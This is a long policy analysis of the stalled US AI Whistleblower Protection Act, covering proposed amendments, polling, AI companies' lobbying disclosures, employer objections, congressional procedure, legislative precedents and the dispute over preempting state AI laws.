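| Let officials seek a court order while a case continues | California law; federal mine safety law | Moderate company opposition |
| Protect some disclosures to the public | Foreign laws | Strong opposition over trade secrets |

The change to danger reports may matter more than any of the three in the August article. As written, the bill protects a report about a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues fear that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by citing almost any response. The reasonable-belief rule should soften this, but company lawyers could still argue over whether a response was appropriate. Federal employees face no such requirement.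 The change would also be simpler than creating a new right, because it only deletes a few words.

The penalties would be much harder to pass. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue could face a $50 million fine for a single violation, nearly three times the SEC penalty the advocates cite. The draft would also allow up to five years in prison for deliberately retaliating against someone who disclosed a "substantial and specific" danger. Because the bill mainly protects such disclosures, the heavier sentence could apply to many of the cases it covers.

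The 2026 draft's biggest departure from American practice, as it acknowledges, is its protection for public disclosure. It would protect workers who went public after official channels had failed, who reasonably believed those channels were futile, or who believed the danger was imminent and serious. Koch and Ganz, who helped write the draft, also helped write the June 2025 brief, which addressed companies' worries about trade secrets by explaining that workers could share them with oversight bodies but not with the public. The 2026 draft excludes classified information but not trade secrets, so it would weaken one of the advocates' best answers to business objections.

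A longer list of requests also gives opponents more chances to bargain. In California, late amendments to the state's AI safety law narrowed who could qualify for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). If the federal bill gets a markup, its supporters might do best to ask for the simpler danger standard, the silencing ban and the equity sentence, and leave the prison terms and visas for another bill.

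### What the polls say

In the most relevant poll, 70 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported whistleblower protections for AI company employees. The AI Policy Institute conducted the poll itself, questioning 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes the proposal in a few words and publishes the full question separately.

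The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the results to match the population. The reported margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole sample and wider for each party, so the poll shows no clear difference between Republicans and Democrats. It also doesn't show that many voters would choose a candidate based on this issue. Respondents liked most safety measures, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

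There is little other polling on AI whistleblowers. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants tougher AI rules, compiled polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). The compilation covers chatbots, deepfakes, weapons and state laws, but it lists no question about whistleblowers.

The National Whistleblower Center's 2026 appeal relies on a poll from 2020. In the appeal, Smulison reports that 81 percent of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritise stronger laws for employees who report corporate fraud, but doesn't mention the poll's age. Marist interviewed 1,152 adults that September, according to *Marist Survey Results* on Whistleblower Network News. The site sponsored the poll, and Kohn was a contributing editor there.

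Pollsters asked whether such laws should be an immediate priority, a less urgent priority or no priority at all, without mentioning AI. *Exclusive Marist Poll* (Schweller, 2020) reported that more than a quarter of respondents called them an immediate priority, so the 81 percent must include many who chose the less urgent answer. Forty-four percent of likely voters said they would be more likely to vote for a congressional candidate who supported these laws, and 3 percent said they would be less likely.

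## What have AI companies and business groups said about the bill?

No major AI company seems to have publicly endorsed or opposed the bill. Polls suggest that few voters would approve of a company opposing AI whistleblowers. No AI developer signed the June 2025 letter or was among the early endorsers that Coons's office named. Senator Chuck Grassley's office described the letter's signers as "leading whistleblower and AI groups", but the AI groups were advocacy organisations.

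Web searches found no statement on the bill from OpenAI or Anthropic, but such searches can miss conference remarks and would not find private calls to senators' offices. The best remaining evidence is companies' lobbying disclosures to Congress.

### What the lobbying reports contain

Companies that lobby the federal government must file a quarterly report listing their total lobbying spending, the issues they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their lobbyists' names. They don't have to say whether they wanted a bill to pass or fail, or how much they spent on any one bill. They are supposed to list bill numbers where feasible, but some list many and others list none.

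Meta is the only large AI company whose lobbying reports are known to name the bill. Quiver Quantitative, a site that republishes lobbying data, has two Meta reports that list S. 1792. The amount on one of them matches the $5.8 million that Meta spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

In these entries, Meta lists the bill as a subject of its lobbying but doesn't state which side it took. Meta may not have put much effort into the bill, which appears in a long list that also includes the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though that act had already become law. Meta may have been lobbying on how that law would work in practice, or it may carry bill names over from one report to the next.

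OpenAI's reports are much less specific. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending and topics such as "artificial intelligence" and "cybersecurity", but no bills. OpenAI contacted the Labor Department, which would handle complaints under the whistleblower bill, but the topics listed for that contact are just as general. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter gave a similar list of topics for the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter.

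Anthropic names particular bills in its lobbying reports, so the absence of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a little more informative. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists the SPEED Act, on infrastructure permits, and the GAIN AI Act, on chip exports. For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed bills on children's online safety, the future economy and export controls, along with AI provisions in the defence bill. The defence entry can't refer to the whistleblower amendment, because Grassley and Coons didn't propose it until June.

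Neither Anthropic report names S. 1792 or H.R. 3460, but both reports include a general entry on AI legislation that could cover the bills. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

There is less evidence on Google and Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists children's online safety, copyright, chips and workforce training among Google's topics for early 2026, and AI in education, tax, digital trade and patents among Microsoft's. This is only a news summary, so the companies' full reports might still list the bill.

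xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has no known position. Its founder, Elon Musk, did support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill with whistleblower protections that the governor vetoed in 2024, but he was backing the whole bill.

| Company | Known public position on the bill | Evidence from lobbying reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Late 2025 report gives topics, no bills |
| Anthropic | None | Late 2025 and early 2026 reports name other bills |
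| Google | None | News summary for early 2026 gives other topics |
| Meta | None | Two reports list S. 1792, without a side |
| Microsoft | None | News summary for early 2026 gives other topics |
| xAI (SpaceX) | None | None known |

### The trade groups

A company that doesn't want to criticise a bill under its own name can let a trade group do it. The largest, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, has no known position on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Chamber's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 lists about twenty bills under labour, including the Modern Worker Empowerment Act, and several AI proposals under science. Neither list includes the whistleblower bill.

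The Chamber does pay attention to whistleblower law, since the finance part of the same report lists the SEC's whistleblower rules. It also objects openly to individual provisions. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asked Congress to drop limits on stock buybacks by defence contractors and cited the section by number.

Transparency International U.S., a whistleblower advocate, wrote in a December 2025 letter against overriding state AI laws that the "same industry actors demanding preemption have consistently opposed federal legislation". The group was referring to federal technology laws in general and named no company, so its statement isn't evidence that anyone lobbied against this bill.

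### What companies did about state whistleblower rules

California's SB 53 is the closest comparison. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, shortly before the legislature's final vote. Its announcement listed the whistleblower protections among SB 53's main requirements. OpenAI did not endorse it. In an August 2025 letter to the governor, it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had made similar safety commitments to the federal government or under European rules. OpenAI was objecting to duplicate regulation, which had little to do with whistleblowers.

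The late amendments that Winshell reported are a better clue to companies' views. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not be protected. It is unclear which companies, if any, asked for this limit. Any that did would probably also dislike the federal bill, because it covers all employees and independent contractors.

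New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is even harder to interpret. Its sponsors first proposed it with employee protections, but the legislature passed it without them. Legislators may have dropped the protections because of industry pressure, or because they were partly redundant with New York's general whistleblower law, which already covers private-sector workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

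All of this is weaker evidence of companies' views than a statement on the federal bill would be. Both state laws also require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a company might accept the whistleblower rules to get a better deal on something else. The remedies differ too, so a company that was happy with SB 53 could still object to the federal bill's double back pay. Companies may also accept a state law because they hope Congress will later replace it. Anthropic, though, urged Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. It has since circulated its own draft federal bill.

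SB 53 has probably reduced what the federal bill would cost the largest developers, because it already requires them to run an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers and to tell staff about their rights. The extra cost of a federal law would fall more heavily on smaller AI companies and on businesses that only use AI.

### What employers could object to

The most detailed business-side commentary on the bill is *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. It is advice to clients and partly an advertisement for the firm's services. It doesn't oppose the bill, but it raises several of the points that a business lobby would probably make.

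Fisher Phillips suggested that trade groups comment on the bill's scope, because it might cover every business that uses AI as well as developers. This is a fair reading, since the bill defines AI broadly and counts breaking federal law while using AI as a violation. A bank employee who reported that a lending model discriminated against borrowers could be protected, even if the bank had bought the model from another company.

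The case for this bill has rested mostly on secrecy inside AI developers, which Congress could address with a narrower law. Limiting the bill to developers would be an easy concession if business groups ever asked for one, but it would leave out workers who see AI cause harm in hospitals or banks. Supporters can argue that these workers deserve protection no matter who built the model.

**Vague standards.** Fisher Phillips warned of complaints about "allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards deemed insufficient, or other subjective concerns". Bias is a poor example of a subjective concern, because a biased hiring tool may well break federal discrimination law. Whether safeguards are sufficient is more subjective, since experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is.

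The usual reply is that the bill's key phrase, a "substantial and specific" danger, isn't new, since federal employees have been covered by the same wording for decades. Sayidali and colleagues call protection for reports of such a danger the bill's defining feature. In a 2010 case about the former head of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A judge could ask the same questions about an AI model, though likelihood would be much harder to estimate for a risk that has never materialised.

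The reply is weaker for the rest of the definition, which requires a failure to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Nobody knows yet what an appropriate response to a dangerous model is. Advocates fear that companies will exploit the wording, and companies could also fear that juries will interpret it broadly.

Luskin has proposed adding protection for people who report that a company broke its own safety rules. This might help because workers and employers would then have a written standard to argue over, but companies might write vaguer rules to avoid being caught breaking them.

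No company or trade group seems to have publicly objected that the bill could expose trade secrets, but this is an obvious concern for businesses that depend on secret training methods. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The bill partly addresses this concern by protecting disclosures only to a short list of recipients, which excludes newspapers and competitors.

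Since 2016, federal law has also allowed workers to give trade secrets to officials in confidence when reporting a suspected violation of law. The bill would go further by covering dangers that are legal and letting workers report them to any member of Congress. If a member then revealed a secret in a floor speech, the company would have almost no legal recourse. That risk seems small, but it is the part of the trade secrets objection that supporters haven't fully answered.

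**Overlap with existing law.** NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has argued that much of a state AI bill, SB 5, duplicated federal and state laws that already applied to AI. Nobody seems to have publicly made a similar argument about the whistleblower bill, but it would be partly right. An AI worker who reports securities fraud already has federal protection, and one in New York who reports a serious danger to public safety has state protection.

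The overlap is much smaller for dangers that break no law, and that gap led to the 2024 "right to warn" letter that LawAI quotes. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), the July paper by Gitau and colleagues, adds that AI workers now depend on a "patchwork of statutes across states and designed for other industries". One federal rule might be simpler for a company with staff in several states, but only if it replaced the state rules, and the bill has no provision that would do so.

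**Litigation costs.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Policy Priorities 2026* (2026) calls private rights of action, which let individuals sue, "prone to abuse". That comment was about privacy law, which the Chamber wants regulators and state attorneys general to enforce. The Chamber doesn't appear to have made the same argument about the whistleblower bill. Fisher Phillips told employers to expect to keep more records, including emails and Slack messages, in case they had to defend a decision.

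The bill puts some obstacles in the way of weak claims, such as requiring workers to go through the Labor Department before they can sue. Fisher Phillips told its clients that deliberately false reports would get no protection. But the penalty for filing a frivolous complaint is small. Under the airline procedure that the bill borrows, the worker can be ordered to pay at most $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

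The potential awards are large by the standards of most workplaces. Based on Gitau and colleagues' pay figures for the median Anthropic engineer, double back pay for one lost year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, before equity. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to, especially with legal fees on top.

Fisher Phillips noted that the bill would let workers go to court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement. It did not argue against this, and no one else seems to have done so publicly. Employers often prefer arbitration because it is private and has no jury. For an AI company, privacy may be the more important reason, since a trial could expose internal safety research, though a judge can seal sensitive evidence.

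Congress has made exceptions like this before. In 2010 it barred employers from forcing corporate fraud whistleblowers into arbitration, and in 2022 it did the same for sexual harassment and assault claims. The House passed the 2022 law 335 to 97, so a good number of Republicans have accepted a ban on forced arbitration that, like the whistleblower bill's, was limited to one kind of case.

The strongest of these objections are that the bill is too broad and too vague, and Congress could fix both problems by editing the bill's definitions. The dispute over remedies may be harder to settle, because any cut to them that satisfied employers would make workers less willing to risk reporting.

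### AI money in politics

Business groups could afford to fight the bill. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put federal lobbying by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations at $41.8 million in the first half of 2026. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues, and that the Chamber had more of these lobbyists than Microsoft or Meta.

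The election money has mostly gone to groups on either side of the fight over how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic also set up a smaller committee that gives to both parties and relies on employee donations of up to $5,000 a year, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

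There is no sign that any of this money was meant to help or hurt the whistleblower bill. The spending might make some members nervous about voting for any AI rule, but anyone is unlikely to spend millions against a member for supporting a bill that doesn't restrict what companies can build.

### Why has industry said so little?

No AI company has said that it accepts the bill. Some may accept it anyway, since it would place little burden on the largest developers and Anthropic has endorsed similar protections in California. But a company could easily earn some goodwill by saying so, particularly OpenAI, whose exit agreements prompted the bill. Companies that accept the bill without saying so are therefore probably indifferent to it at best.

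Companies may also be reluctant to criticise whistleblowers in public, since an AI company that opposed the bill would invite questions about what its employees might report. This could explain why individual companies are quiet, but it doesn't explain why the trade groups are, since the Chamber openly fought parts of the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010 and 2011. It argued then that workers should have to report problems inside the company first.

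The best explanation is probably that business groups don't expect the bill to advance. It has had no hearing, and lobbyists have more urgent bills. Fisher Phillips told its clients in June 2025 that budget negotiations and other priorities could sidetrack it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this explanation, since it came when that bill was close to passing.

Expectations for the bill rose briefly. Whitford (2025), in *AI regulation debate offers possible opening for US whistleblower bill*, suggested that it could gain traction after Congress rejected a ban on state AI laws that July. The Meta report that can be dated covers the same quarter, which is consistent with Meta starting to watch the bill once it seemed to have a chance. But one report is weak evidence, and Meta might have listed the bill anyway.

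If this explanation is right, supporters shouldn't count on industry staying quiet, because a hearing or a serious attempt to add the text to a larger bill would give companies their first real reason to take a position. They would probably say they support whistleblowers but ask for a narrower definition of AI, smaller awards and a requirement to report inside the company first.

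## Why has the bill stayed in committee, and what could move it?

Neither committee holding the bill has given it a hearing or a markup, so business groups have had little to fight so far. No committee leader has publicly explained why the bill hasn't moved. Congress has considered other AI bills and other whistleblower bills in the same period, and those offer better clues to the delay than the leaders' statements do.

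### Why the labour committees have it

The bill went to the labour committees because its official purpose, according to Legisletter, is to "prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers" who report AI problems. It would not change the rules for how companies build or release AI, so the technology committees had little basis for handling it.

Grassley might have kept the bill in his own Judiciary Committee by drafting it differently. Like the AI bill, his Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, which became law in 2020, forbids employers to punish whistleblowers and sends complaints to the Labor Department. But he and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wrote it as an amendment to a 2004 antitrust law, and Judiciary handles antitrust. The 2017 version went to Judiciary, which Grassley then chaired, and he reported it to the full Senate without amendment, according to LegiScan's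 *US SB807*. He could have tried something similar for AI by amending federal trade secrets law, which Judiciary also handles. He needs Bill Cassidy's help to move the bill he introduced.

Grassley still has some influence as chair of Judiciary. His committee can't amend or report S. 1792, but it can hold a hearing on how AI companies treat whistleblowers, and Cassidy has responded to a Judiciary hearing before. In autumn 2025, Cassidy opened a HELP hearing on AI by submitting testimony from a Judiciary subcommittee hearing that Josh Hawley had chaired the month before. Parents at that earlier hearing had described how AI platforms exploited their children, and Cassidy said this was why he and Hawley had written to AI developers, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact on American Families*.

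Grassley could also bypass HELP. Senate rules let a senator have a new bill placed directly on the calendar instead of sent to a committee, usually with the majority leader's cooperation. He did this with the antitrust bill in 2019, when he no longer chaired Judiciary. He introduced it on 24 July and it was on the calendar the next day, according to the U.S. Senate's *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019* (2019). Because S. 1792 is already in committee, he would have to reintroduce its text as a new bill, which would still need unanimous consent or 60 votes to advance.

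### What the committee leaders have said and done

None of the four committee leaders has a known public position on the bill. Cassidy received the 22-group letter in June 2025 but is not known to have answered it publicly.

Cassidy's prepared remarks at the autumn hearing are the best evidence of what he wants from AI policy. He talked about faster clinical trials, personalised teaching, training workers whose jobs might disappear, and protecting children from chatbots, but he didn't mention whistleblowers. He said that government should not stifle innovation and that a one-size-fits-all approach would not work, "but something is needed". The bill restricts no AI product and should fit easily with that position, so he may not have given it much thought.

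Bernie Sanders and Bobby Scott, the senior members on the Democratic side, seem unlikely to object to stronger remedies for workers. Scott is the lead sponsor of two labour bills, the Raise the Wage Act and the LET'S Protect Workers Act. He and Sanders can't schedule a markup, but either could ask the chair for one. Neither seems to have done so in public.

There is even less evidence about Tim Walberg, who chairs Education and Workforce, beyond the bills that have come out of his committee. Of the nine related labour bills Legisletter lists, only two were on the House calendar, both from February 2026 and both sponsored by Kevin Kiley of California. They deal with when a business may treat workers as independent contractors instead of employees, and would generally favour businesses. The whistleblower bill would give employees and contractors a new reason to sue, so Walberg may like it less.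 But Republican labour bills stall too. The National Right-to-Work Act, with 123 cosponsors, had not moved since its referral in February 2025.

### Which explanations have evidence

Cassidy's other priorities are fairly well documented in his remarks, but by themselves they do not explain much of the delay. The bill is short enough for a committee to mark up in a morning if its chair wants to.

The evidence that employers blocked the bill is weak. Legisletter lists eight lobbying filings on S. 1792 from BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft. The filings are the clearest sign so far of sustained business interest in the bill, but Legisletter doesn't report which side BSA took. The list also omits Meta's reports, so it may be missing others. Nothing public shows that BSA, Meta or anyone else asked either committee to hold the bill back.

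The bill's lack of a deadline is easier to establish. If Congress does nothing, no programme loses its funding and no existing protection lapses, so members can always leave the bill for another year. This may have influenced Cassidy or Walberg, but that is only a reasonable guess.

A scandal could create the urgency the bill lacks. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Neither her dismissal nor the firing of three safety researchers in October led to a hearing on the bill, partly because outsiders can rarely tell whether a dismissal was retaliation, which makes these cases awkward subjects for a hearing.

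Members have also been trying to write one large AI law. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were debating whether to make AI companies demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, Law360). In the House, Jay Obernolte has been leading a broad draft, so he must divide his attention between it and H.R. 3460.

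However, no leader has said that the whistleblower bill must wait for a larger law. It had been in committee for more than a year when Obernolte released his draft in June 2026, so the draft can't explain the early delay. Members can also advance parts of a package separately. In July, House members from both parties took the provisions on audits and transparency reports for advanced AI developers from Obernolte's draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

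The most likely explanation is that nobody with power over either committee has wanted the bill enough to schedule it, and nothing has forced them to. This explanation is harder to document than a lobbying campaign or a deliberate hold, but it requires fewer assumptions.

### The AI bills that did get out of committee

The House Science Committee sent ten AI bills to the full House on 25 June 2026. According to the committee, eight passed with no votes against and the other two passed 34 to 1. Those two dealt with AI literacy in schools and with measuring data centres' energy and water use, and a different Republican voted against each.

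Most of the ten bills would fund research and education or direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidelines. One would create a national AI research resource, and another would give the federal centre that works on AI standards and security a basis in law. None would give anyone a new right to sue a company.

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which passed 29 to 0, is the closest of the ten to the whistleblower bill. It would create a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities and failures, and a national database of them. The committee's summary doesn't mention protection for people who make reports, so an employee who reported a flaw to the database could still lose their job over it unless another law applied. The two bills would work well together, but Congress sent the flaw-reporting bill to the Science Committee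 and the whistleblower bill to the labour committees.

The committee got these votes partly by putting off arguments. Obernolte proposed raising the security centre's budget from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also wanted more money but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull the data centre bill if she offered an amendment on how data centres affect nearby communities. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained afterwards that Republicans had barred some Democratic proposals (Office of Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026).

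Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee, presumably including these ten, had reached the House floor by mid-September. So even if Walberg had marked up H.R. 3460 in June and every committee member had voted for it, it might well have been left waiting for a floor vote too.

### The contractor whistleblower bill

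The House passed H.R. 5578, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, on 20 July 2026, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has stayed in committee. H.R. 5578 passed by voice vote under suspension of the rules, and nobody spoke against it, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

The bill would strengthen existing protections for people who work for federal contractors and grant recipients. It would also prohibit retaliation against those who refuse an order to break the law on a contract. Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who managed the debate, presented the bill mainly as a way to catch fraud and waste of taxpayers' money. He cited an inspector general's finding that weak protections had discouraged contractors from coming forward.

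Some of the text of H.R. 5578 closely resembles the AI bill's. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and bar employers from using an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to take away a worker's rights. A Republican House accepted both the vague-sounding danger standard and the arbitration limit without asking for a recorded vote, which is some of the best evidence that similar provisions in the AI bill need not keep it from passing. Read literally, H.R. 5578 could also protect an employee of an AI company with federal contracts who reported a dangerous model, although Burlison described it as covering dangers related to a contract or grant.

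It was also an easier bill in other ways, because it amends existing laws and applies to organisations that have chosen to take federal money. It had well-placed sponsors in the House, where Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the Oversight Committee, worked on it with the committee's Republican chairman, James Comer. Even so, the two chambers had to agree on one text. The Senate contractor bill on the House floor listing for 30 November was presumably the same proposal.

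### How the antitrust whistleblower bill became law

The closest precedent is the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, which protects workers who report price fixing and other antitrust crimes. It began with a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Leahy introduced the first version in 2012, according to Fuqua, Ellis and Griffith. Like the AI bill, the antitrust act covers contractors and uses the airline complaint procedure, with the same 180-day wait before a worker can sue. Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons cosponsored the 2017 and 2019 versions.

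| Version | Senate passage, each time by unanimous consent | What the House did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (S. 42) | 4 November 2013 | Held it at the desk from 12 November; no vote |
| 2015 (S. 1599) | 22 July 2015 | No vote |
| 2017 (S. 807) | 15 November 2017 | Held it at the desk from 16 November; no vote |
| 2019 (S. 2258) | 17 October 2019 | Passed it by voice vote on 8 December 2020 |

The Senate passed the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act by unanimous consent in 2015, after Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, requested it near the end of the day's business. Leahy said the Judiciary Committee had refined the bill in two successive Congresses, partly to make clear that it protected only reports of crimes, according to the Congressional Record's *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2015* (2015). The Senate passed the bill the same way in 2019, again at McConnell's request,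 according to the Congressional Record's *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019* (2019).

The House was the obstacle. ProPublica's record of the 2013 version and LegiScan's record of the 2017 version both end with the bill "held at the desk", meaning the House received it but didn't send it to a committee. Majority leaders could have called it up at almost any time but never did. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Grassley-Leahy Bill to Protect Whistleblowers in Criminal Antitrust Cases* said in 2017 that the House had also ignored the two earlier versions.

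In 2020, the bill gained House sponsors who could get it to the floor. Joe Neguse, a Colorado Democrat, introduced a companion on 11 September, and the House referred it only to its Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB8226*. Neguse led the bill with Jerrold Nadler, the committee's chairman, and with David Cicilline and Jim Sensenbrenner, the chairman and senior Republican of the antitrust subcommittee, according to the Office of Congressman Joe Neguse's *Neguse Legislation to Protect Whistleblowers Passes the House with Bipartisan Support* (2020). The Senate's bill, which had been waiting for almost 11 months when Neguse introduced the companion, passed the House 88 days after that.

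On the floor, Neguse thanked Nadler, Cicilline and the majority leader for bringing up the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, supported the bill and stressed that it did not protect people who had instigated the crime themselves (Congressional Record, *Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2019*, 2020). President Trump signed it on 23 December (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Applauds Passage of the Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act*).

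The new sponsors may not have made the difference, since they may have joined because House leaders had already decided to pass the bill. Party control had also changed, from Republicans when the House ignored the first three versions to Democrats in 2020. That is a bad sign for the AI bill, which needs a Republican House to act, though the vote on H.R. 5578 suggests that today's House Republicans are more willing to pass whistleblower bills. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Adds Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act to DOL-Administered Whistleblower Protection Programs* (2020) mentions another possible cause, a major antitrust case that began with a whistleblower and involved two Korean oil companies. The case gave supporters a concrete example of what the law would protect. The AI bill's supporters can point to the OpenAI exit agreements, but not to a whistleblower report that led to a major federal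 case.

The antitrust bill also placed fewer demands on employers. It protected only reports of crimes, and a worker who won would get back pay with interest rather than double back pay. It did not ban forced arbitration, and it gave workers 180 days to file a complaint. Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center called the 2015 version "narrow but important". Even with those terms and no objection in the Senate, the bill took eight years from first introduction to become law.

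### What would have to happen by 3 January

The four weeks that remain could be enough time to pass the AI bill on its own. The House passed the antitrust bill on 8 December 2020, and it became law 15 days later. But the Senate had approved that bill more than a year earlier, while the AI bill still has to pass both chambers. Ordinary committee and floor action would probably take too long, so the table is based on the fastest route.

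| Step left | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| Get the bill out of HELP, or put a new copy on the Senate calendar | Any senator, including Cassidy, can object to releasing it; a new copy avoids that but needs time and usually John Thune's cooperation |
| Pass the Senate by unanimous consent | Any senator; Thune, by keeping the request off the floor |
| Get a House vote under suspension of the rules | The Speaker and majority leader, who would normally listen to Walberg |
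| Win two thirds in the House | 146 members, if all 435 vote |
| Agree on one text | Any senator, if the House changes the bill and sends it back |
| Get the president's approval | The president, by vetoing it or, late in the session, by not signing it |

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before those days run out, an unsigned bill dies, so a bill that reached him after 22 December would need his signature to become law. In 2020 Trump received the antitrust bill on 11 December and signed it on the last of his ten days.

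Cassidy's agreement would help most in the Senate. Senators often defer to a committee's chair on that committee's bills, and if he did not object, HELP could release the bill without meeting. Sponsors could also seek support from John Kennedy, the other Louisiana senator, who cosponsored the antitrust bill in 2017 and 2019 but has not joined this one. In the House, support from Walberg, ideally together with Scott, would be the equivalent of Nadler's support in 2020.

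If either chair had doubts, Grassley could offer the terms Congress accepted in 2020, such as ordinary back pay and no protection for workers who caused the problem they reported. Advocates would dislike the smaller awards, but the bill would still protect people who report dangers that aren't illegal. He would need to make the offer before the Senate voted, because both chambers would have to agree again to any later change.

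## How does the fight over state AI laws affect the bill?

The largest AI fight in this Congress is over whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. The labour committees have had no part in it. Since May 2025, Republican leaders and the White House have tried several times to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Some of the whistleblower bill's sponsors have led that effort, and others have helped to defeat it.

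### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025, the day before Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years. The vote was 29 to 24, with Democrats united against it, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). Committee chair Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, said the language came from Jay Obernolte and members of the House AI task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Obernolte introduced H.R. 3460 the day after the vote.

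The two proposals can be reconciled, since someone who thinks AI rules should be federal can want a federal whistleblower law and no state AI laws. Obernolte told the committee that Congress had to get its "act together" and regulate AI in interstate commerce itself.

Republicans had put the moratorium in their budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority through reconciliation. Congress designed that process for taxes and spending, and the Senate's Byrd Rule lets a senator challenge any provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental". If the challenge succeeds, senators need 60 votes to keep the provision. Obernolte tried to avoid this by arguing that the moratorium would protect $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with AI. The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP,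 an association of privacy professionals.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and does not sponsor the whistleblower bill, led the effort to fit the moratorium to the budget rules. Under the Senate version, a state could keep enforcing its AI laws only if it gave up federal broadband money. Supporters and opponents disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) described a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

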